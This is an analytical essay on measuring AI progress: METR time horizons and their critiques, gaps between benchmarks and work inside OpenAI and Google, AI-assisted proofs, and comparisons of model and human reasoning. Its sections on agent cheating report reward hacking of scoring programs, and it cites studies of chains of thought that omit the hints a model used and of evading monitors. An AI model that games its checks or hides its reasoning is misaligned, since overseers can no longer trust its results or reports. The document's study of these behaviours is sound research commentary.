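Most of the models that crossed the flat stretch came before 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so the growth since then has been in the range where METR's assumption roughly holds. The flat stretch therefore exaggerates the progress of the GPT-4 generation, but not the growth from one hour to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the same regular relationship may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a week and a month, horizons could rise sharply without agents having improved much. If difficulty suddenly starts rising faster with task length, real improvement would look like a stall.

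Surprisingly, when they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result also almost coincided with METR's graph. METR may therefore be measuring general ability at software tasks quite well even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. The ranking of the models and the overall rise in ability deserve more trust than the claim that a particular model has a horizon of, say, 12 hours rather than 8.

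### When agents cheat

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because a successful cheat scores as well as honest work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before changing any marks. When METR revised its tasks in January, it removed or rewrote some that were easy to cheat on.

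Finding the cheating still leaves the question of how to count it, which has become more important with recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Imagine an agent that passes 60% of eight-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. It has honestly finished 40%, cheated on 20% and failed the other 40%. With the slope from the worked example, its horizon depends on what the evaluator does with the runs in which it cheated:

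| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as success | 60% | 12 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count it as failure | 40% | 5 hours 20 minutes |

An employer who wants the work done should count runs in which the agent cheated as failures. Someone who wants to know what the agent could do without cheating might exclude those runs, but that assumes it would have done as well on them as on the rest, and it may have cheated because it was stuck. Counting the runs as successes makes sense only if the question is whether an agent can get past an automatic check.

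Evaluators can also mistakenly penalise agents for following instructions correctly. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which the instructions gave agents a score to aim for, and the agents were then penalised for optimising towards it. When a task is ambiguous about what counts as success, some of the apparent cheating is the task writer's fault.

### Whether the tasks resemble work

Several critics think the graph misleads people even where METR's arithmetic is sound. *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing large conclusions about AGI, national competition or individual models from just 14 samples. Its best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four hours. A reader of those results would probably put the 50% point near two hours, but the fitted curve put it at 59 minutes because the zero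 success rate on the longer tasks lowered the whole curve.

This is a serious objection to ranking two models with similar horizons, but a weaker one to the trend, which depends on many models and on an increase from minutes to days. METR has also partly addressed it by adding tasks. With the January task set, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

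Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the tasks themselves. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", using features meant to capture how real work differs from a tidy test. On the messier half of the tasks that take a person a minute or more, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph of these results should have been the main one, because it comes closest to what software engineers do, and that the measure would then have attracted far less attention.

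METR concedes much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when a person, rather than a program, assesses the work as a whole. But the 30% ceiling comes from the models of early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so it can't be a guide to agents that now finish week-long tasks. The criticism still holds in one respect, which is that an agent's horizon on the work people actually want done may be far below its horizon on METR's tasks.

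Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to estimate how far the length of tasks models can handle in companies' own work falls below METR-style horizons. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

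A gap of 33 or 41 times doesn't contradict METR, which has said that it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam is also comparing real measurements with extrapolations that other people made from METR's data. A bigger problem is that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A doubling on METR's tasks would mean a doubling at work only if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the gap will keep widening, but they count against any forecast that simply applies METR's doubling time to office work.

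### Other ways to measure the same growth

METR repeated its analysis in fields other than software and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly. Estimates based on WeirdML, a separate benchmark, showed a similar growth rate in early 2026, with a doubling time of about five months, but horizons almost four times as long as METR's. The growth rate seems to vary less between tests than the horizon does.

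In some fields, a time horizon may not mean much, because the measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own finding that human time barely predicted AI success at understanding videos. A person may have to watch a film for an hour to answer an easy question about it. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Agents may be improving quickly at such work, but time horizons will not show how quickly.

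Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) doesn't use human time at all. Its statistical method resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, from which models passed which tests. The index can therefore cover a far wider range of tasks than METR's, and a wrong guess about how long a task takes a person can't distort it. But nobody can say how many hours of work a ten-point gain is worth, and a high score doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead the index.

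The index is still useful for checking a trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the ECI became about twice as fast from early 2024, when METR's horizons also began to double more quickly. The acceleration is therefore unlikely to be an accident of METR's choice of tasks. But the two measures share a weakness, because both rely heavily on questions whose answers a program can mark.

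They agree less about the past year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at the company has roughly doubled in speed, and the November forecasts use this estimate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and the interval for the speedup runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period already falls after the acceleration of 2024, so this would be a second acceleration.

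Time horizons show no clear sign of a second acceleration. In January 2026, METR's figure for the period since 2024 was a doubling every 89 days (just under three months), and in November it was every 3.6 months. If the whole field had doubled its speed in between, the doubling time should have fallen well below three months. It may not have fallen because the assessment covers one company, while METR's graph covers the best models from all of them. Another possible reason is that the November tasks are different from those in January. An acceleration in the spring could also have gone undetected, since by then the old test could no longer measure the best models properly.

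Outsiders can't easily tell which reason is right, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. The evidence for a doubling time of about four months since 2024 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the pace has doubled again since October 2025.

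## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to real work

Unlike much paid work, most of the tasks behind these trends can be graded automatically. Forecasts of office automation therefore depend on whether agents that improve at these tasks also improve at other work. Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that they do, but also that agents are far less dependable at real work than their benchmark results imply.

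### Why the gains might not carry over

Reinforcement learning needs a great many scored attempts. A program can score a piece of code in seconds, but experts are much slower. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rated criticisms of philosophical arguments by hand, and even short criticisms took about 5 to 15 minutes each. At ten minutes each, scoring a million attempts would take one person about 83 working years.

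A company can use another language model to grade answers, but training then rewards whatever that grader scores highly. If the grader scores confident answers above correct ones, the new model will learn to sound confident. Slow results are a separate problem. A laboratory may wait a year to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then it may not know whether the idea or its execution was at fault.

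Some skill should carry over. Most judgement tasks have checkable parts, such as the code for an experiment, and a habit such as rechecking a doubtful step is useful almost anywhere. Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were also better at judging philosophical arguments, but that letting a model reason at length before answering didn't usually help. The second finding counts against easy transfer, because long reasoning is the main thing that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has produced. Their tests used models such as Claude Opus 4, which is more than a year old, so newer models may make better use of the extra thinking.

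### METR's judgement tasks

Kinniment and colleagues included judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, while another summary quotes METR as calling some "borderline-useful". The two accounts may be compatible, since METR might not use a borderline design, but they leave it unclear how close the models came to producing a useful one.

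Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, a skill close to the research taste that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on. How bad the models' result is depends on how many first drafts by METR's own staff would have passed, because a research group that rejects most of its own ideas will also reject most of a model's.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. The dataset contains 951 criticisms of 442 short arguments on subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Human raters scored each criticism from 0 to 1 on several qualities, and models must predict those scores.

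One of the arguments claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The human raters gave the objection almost no credit, and the main rater gave it 0 for both strength and correctness. Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

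*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses the same dataset, gives the formula for turning such disagreements into a score:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the size of the difference between the model's mark and the human's. Centrality is how much the criticized point matters to the argument, dead weight is how much of the criticism is beside the point, and "single issue" is how far the criticism sticks to one point. A model that agrees with the human on every mark has a loss of 0. On the Aunt Dahlia example, Opus 4's marks for strength and correctness alone add 0.28 to its loss.

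Emery Cooper rated nearly every criticism, so a model's score mostly measures agreement with one person. The other raters talked through their largest disagreements with Cooper, so if METR's human comparison comes from them, they had an advantage over any newcomer. But the dataset also contains an accidental shortcut that should help the models. Criticisms written by language models are mostly weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are nearly always strong, so a model could do well just by recognising the style. If models still fall short of people, they probably have worse judgement on these questions.

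METR has seen the same weakness in tasks closer to real research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR (2026) was also using a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it.

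### Success on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how agents do on work that somebody actually wanted done, which benchmarks can't show. OpenAI published such data on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A task counts only if nobody had to step in.

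The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks they made on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Programming is supposed to be the field where reinforcement learning works best, so the distinction between checkable tasks and judgement tasks doesn't explain all of the difference. Changing a large existing system without breaking it may be hard for agents even when a program could test the result.

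OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement and these figures can both be true, despite the apparent conflict, because the definition of an intern sets no success rate and allows for human direction. An agent can meet the definition by sometimes finishing a three-day task, even if it needs help with half of the three-hour ones.

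The rise from 23% to 46% is the best direct evidence that progress carries over to real work, and it allows a rough estimate of the pace. The odds of success nearly tripled, from about 0.3 to 0.85. If the odds halve whenever a task doubles in length, as in the worked example for METR's curve, the time horizon also nearly tripled. That is about one and a half doublings since March, or one every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months.

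OpenAI's staff changed what they delegated during this period, which could bias the estimate in either direction. People who come to trust agents give them harder work, and the success rate then understates the improvement. People also learn which requests agents can handle and stop making the others, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. The data also leave out work that researchers never delegated, which agents would probably do worse on.

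Google's evidence points to a smaller overall effect. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people remained involved in the parts that AI was beginning to automate. Decrypt's account of the October report adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

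### Naam's comparison with the charts

Naam argues that the companies' data refute the best-known charts of AI progress. The 80% horizons used to represent those charts come from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Dividing them by Naam's ratios gives the horizons inside the companies, which are very short.

| 80% time horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's own work | About 12 minutes | About 9 minutes |
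| Implied by the ECI score of the company's own model | About 6.6 hours (33 times as long) | About 6.2 hours (41 times as long) |
| Implied by the best ECI score from any company on 1 September 2026 | 26.7 hours (133 times as long) | 26.7 hours (177 times as long) |

The choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap look larger. If OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon must be a little over two hours. Faisal puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks at about a working week, 15 to 20 times as long. That gap is still large, but about half the one at 80%.

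Naam's post discusses three objections, which differ a good deal in strength. One is that the ECI is a poor basis for the comparison. The index was not designed to measure hours of work, and a conversion that fits older models may be wrong for newer ones. The 26.7-hour figure does look doubtful. It is nearly nine times the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. That would mean about three doublings in four months, whereas METR's own trend would give one. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore deserve little weight.

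But the conversion can't explain the whole gap. METR's May measurement involved no conversion and came from an older model, yet it is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Errors in the human times METR uses wouldn't fully explain it either. When ErnestScribbler tested a consistent error of a plausible size, the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those companies' data would be poor evidence about the best agents. This is a fair objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the two companies' work with the best model from any company, but not to the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's work with its own model. Anthropic could still be better than its rivals at turning benchmark ability into finished work. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's,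 and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about its research. Until Anthropic releases such data, outsiders have no good reason to assume that its gap between benchmark ability and finished work is much smaller.

The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. METR can check that its tasks have solutions, but people at work sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that turns out to be in someone else's system. Every such request counts as a failure, however able the agent is. Even a small share of them greatly shortens the 80% horizon. The table assumes, as before, that the odds of success on possible tasks halve with each doubling in length.

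| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Correct |
| 10% | Half the true length | 20% too short |
| 15% | A quarter of the true length | 30% too short |
| 20% | Zero, because even a perfect agent only just reaches 80% | 40% too short |

If 15% of the delegated tasks at OpenAI were impossible, an agent with a 50% horizon of 3 hours 20 minutes on the rest would match both of the company's results, finishing about 46% of all tasks in the two-to-four-hour range and having a measured 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. On the possible tasks alone, its 80% horizon would be 50 minutes, and the gap between OpenAI's work and the chart would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 8. A 15% share is believable, and it is consistent with the 79% success rate on training-run checks, since at most 21% of those can have been impossible.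 But the match doesn't prove that 15% is right, because anyone can match two figures by choosing two unknowns.

The same arithmetic applies to any failure unrelated to the task's length, such as when the request was ambiguous or the person stepped in because they changed their mind. An employer can't ignore these cases, since they are part of the job. A good employee would quickly say that a request is impossible, so an agent that spends two hours on it and reports success has failed in a way that matters. The objection therefore weakens the claim that agents have only a thirtieth of the ability the charts imply, but not the claim that they are unreliable at work.

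Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how METR and OpenAI measure the length of a task. METR times skilled contractors who are new to a project. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, they will be shorter for the same work, because the researchers already know the code. If a contractor needs four times as long as an OpenAI researcher, for instance, an eightfold gap would shrink to twofold.

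Gaps this large between kinds of work have appeared before. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models were poor at reading the screen, and it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In the same note, METR describes a bias in benchmarks. People mostly pick tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, so tasks that will stay out of reach for much longer are rarely included. Sometimes the idea of a horizon doesn't apply because a model's success doesn't depend on the length of the task. This happened on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of success.

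The effect of Naam's gap on forecasts depends on whether the gap stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons at work double every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, real work is about a year and a half behind those tasks. If they double every five months, it is about two years behind. Forecasters who expect automation in the 2030s could accept that delay with little change to their forecasts, but it would matter a great deal to those who expect automation in 2027. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. The rise in OpenAI's success rate since March fits that claim, because it implies a doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6, but this estimate is based on only a few months of data about a changing mix of tasks.

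### Developers' speed and the code they would accept

AI companies choose which of their figures to publish. METR's trials with software developers don't have that problem. METR randomly decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, so comparing completion times when AI was allowed and when it wasn't shows how much AI helped, regardless of what the developers believed.

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19% in an early 2025 trial. The best agents of the time could already finish about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's own test, so the trial was the clearest early sign that success on a benchmark might not save anyone time. The setting was also hard for AI, because developers who know a project well have less to gain from help and can lose time checking and correcting the AI's work.

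The result has since reversed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed developers up materially. The uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in the follow-up study is probably too low, and METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Some also run several agents at once now, which makes the time spent on any one task misleading. For example, a developer might give a one-hour job to an agent that takes two hours, and do two hours of other work in the meantime. The job takes twice as long, but the developer finishes three hours of work in two.

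METR also looked at whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, and an agent passes if its code change passes a set of tests. In March 2026, METR reported that many of these passing changes would not be accepted into the project's main version. Tests check whether the program behaves correctly in certain cases. The people who maintain the project also have to understand the new code and work with it for years.

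A moderate rejection rate can shorten time horizons a lot. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of eight-hour tasks and maintainers would accept half of those solutions, its rate of useful work is 30%, and its odds of success fall from 1.5 to about 0.43. With the slope used above, its 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to less than three and a half. Rejected code could therefore account for several-fold differences between benchmark and workplace horizons, even if the agent never fails dramatically. Training may not fix this by itself, because reinforcement learning with the same tests fully rewards code that a maintainer would reject.

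Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to programming.

### How much work people leave to agents

Researchers at OpenAI clearly find agents useful, because they run them constantly. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the company counts eight hours of running time as one agent workday. Agents therefore run for a total of almost 25 hours for each day that a person works, many of them in parallel. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. But running time and spending measure the inputs to research, not its results. Popular AI rightly warns against reading the 3.1 as a threefold increase in speed, since an agent that runs a fruitless experiment overnight adds as much to the total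 as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

At the time of Claude Opus 4.5, only one in a thousand stretches of unattended work in Claude Code lasted more than 42 minutes. Because agents work much faster than people, each of these might equal a few hours of human work, which is not far from the model's 50% horizon of about five hours.

Anthropic's explanation is that people give models less independence than the models can handle. Given OpenAI's figures, users may instead be responding to the agents' unreliability. If agents' success rate falls to 80% on tasks that would take a person only 12 minutes, a user who has to answer for the result has good reason to keep assignments short and watch what the agent does.

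## Whether agents are coming to reason as people do

OpenAI's agents need help with about a fifth of the tasks that would take a person 12 minutes, yet in November 2026 a language model helped to prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. No human researcher has that mix of strengths and weaknesses. AI now matches or beats people's results in some fields, but often by different methods. Its ability to adapt to problems unlike those in its training is harder to measure.

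### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. If it is true, the number of primes up to X never differs from a known formula's estimate by much more than the square root of X. Williams recalls the mathematician Terence Tao explaining in March that people prize the problem because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between previously unrelated fields.

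On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day later. Their checks confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

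Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. In the announcement, which Zvi quotes, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

One step in the proof gives an example of what Claude added. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, which limits the number of points. But repeated zeros are defined by differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude's joint work suggested a substitute, a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates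 one repetition. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum running up to X.

The steps Alpöge lists run from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. A single collaboration can't show how far Claude would have got alone, or with a partner who knew less number theory.

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's observation that most of the results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge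 guided Claude for months. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the open research problems it tried.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation unless P = NP. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of an AI proof had led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof rests on a new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, which is neither of the two that specialists would have expected. Moshkovitz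 called it "some alien craziness" but thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture states that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, although short sequences exist for the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives the slightly stronger lower bound on the sequence's length.

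If mathematicians' work is judged by the true theorems it produces, these results go beyond what any person had managed. But mathematicians also produce explanations that other people can use, and the models did much worse at that. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and puts the Riemann proof last. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November version reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

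Some of this is probably temporary. A version of the Riemann proof with 76,000 lines of code instead of 17 million appeared within five days. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read even for experts, but adds that Claude produced a better-written account of the Unique Games proof when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked for one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion".

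### An uneven set of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a standard that covers more than mathematics. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The ten abilities it scores come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Each is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

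| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scale measures how much of an educated adult's range of abilities a model covers, so superhuman ability in one field doesn't raise the score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, and a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject.

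The most striking score is the zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues think huge context windows cover up this gap without closing it.

Adding up the ten scores assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that people with an extreme deficiency in one area typically struggle in other areas too, and compares several ways of combining the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together instead of adding them, gives GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero for storing memories. If it scored 1 out of 10 there, its geometric mean would rise to about 49%. A total that depends this heavily on one score and on the method of combining them is a poor basis for a forecast, so the ten separate scores are more useful.

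The profile also leaves out abilities that matter for autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions of AGI, points out that the test covers many areas but doesn't require a model to handle conditions unlike any it has encountered, and that it excludes autonomous action altogether. A model could therefore, in principle, score 100 and still be a bad agent.

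The scores are also getting old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still relies on the 2025 figures. Models have improved too much since GPT-5 for that table to show their current weaknesses, though the lack of lasting memory is still central to the argument about learning on the job.

### Comparing how models and people think

Researchers can compare how models and people reason by studying what each writes or says while working, by checking whether both make the same choices and mistakes, or by looking at the computation inside the model. They have found large differences with each approach.

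In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from the goal and checking one's own progress. They looked for these elements in more than 170,000 chains of thought from models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. People abstracted more and monitored their own thinking more. Models tended to list possibilities and work forward step by step, even on loosely defined problems where that worked badly.

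When Kargupta and colleagues gave models an outline of the reasoning structure that tended to succeed on a type of problem, some improved by 60% or more on complex problems. So the models could reason in these ways but often didn't unprompted. The comparison is limited because it covers models from 2025 and very few people, and because people who talk through a problem probably leave out much of their thinking.

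Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, looks like evidence that AI is coming to reason as people do. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on about 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and in nearly every experiment it did so better than the theories psychologists had built for that task. Its predictions also remained accurate under some changes to the experiments. After the training, its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than the original model's did.

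A model can predict what people choose without thinking as they do. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions so that the correct answer was always the same, and Centaur often still gave the answers people had given in the original experiments. It had apparently learned regularities in the data that let it answer without using the question. Centaur may still be useful to psychologists by showing how much of people's behaviour a theory ought to be able to predict.

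The most direct evidence comes from studying models' internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the size of the answer, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the columns and carrying the one, as a person might. It had learned to explain arithmetic differently from how it does it, probably because the explanations in its training text came from people.

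People also misdescribe their own thinking, so a wrong explanation doesn't by itself suggest an inhuman process. The two-track addition is better evidence of one, though a person who estimates the total before working out the last digit does something similar.

### Whether the chain of thought shows the real reasoning

If models can explain a sum wrongly, their chains of thought may misdescribe their reasoning too. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

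A model can easily use a hint like that without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish a chain of thought that justifies an answer from one the model needs to find it. When they made tasks hard enough that models had to write out their working, the models had great trouble hiding what they were doing. A model's chain of thought can therefore be fairly revealing on a hard calculation even if the same model gives a misleading account of an easy decision.

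That makes it important to know how much a model can do without writing. Without a chain of thought, GPT-6 Astra can handle longer questions than GPT-5.5 could, but the highest estimate of its horizon is only two and a half hours. On a task that takes a person a week, the model must still use written text to pass much of its work from one step to the next. But each step can contain more unwritten reasoning than before, which a reader of the text cannot see.

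A similar problem arises in formal mathematics. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The computer check therefore verifies the theorem but not the written proof. Readers can't assume that a model's explanation of a result describes how the model reached it.

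### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills and published a test of it, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that all follow the same hidden rule. For example, one grid might contain scattered shapes, and its partner the same shapes after they have fallen to the bottom. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the missing partner of a new grid, with every cell correct.

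The puzzles use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so stored knowledge should help very little. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) found that people solved about 64% of the harder public set on average, and that nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model without a long chain of thought, scored around 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computing power.

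Chollet concluded from that jump that something had changed. But OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles, and using so much computing power on each puzzle is nearly the opposite of efficient learning.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. The average person scored about 60%. Reasoning models at first scored in the low single digits, but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 85%.

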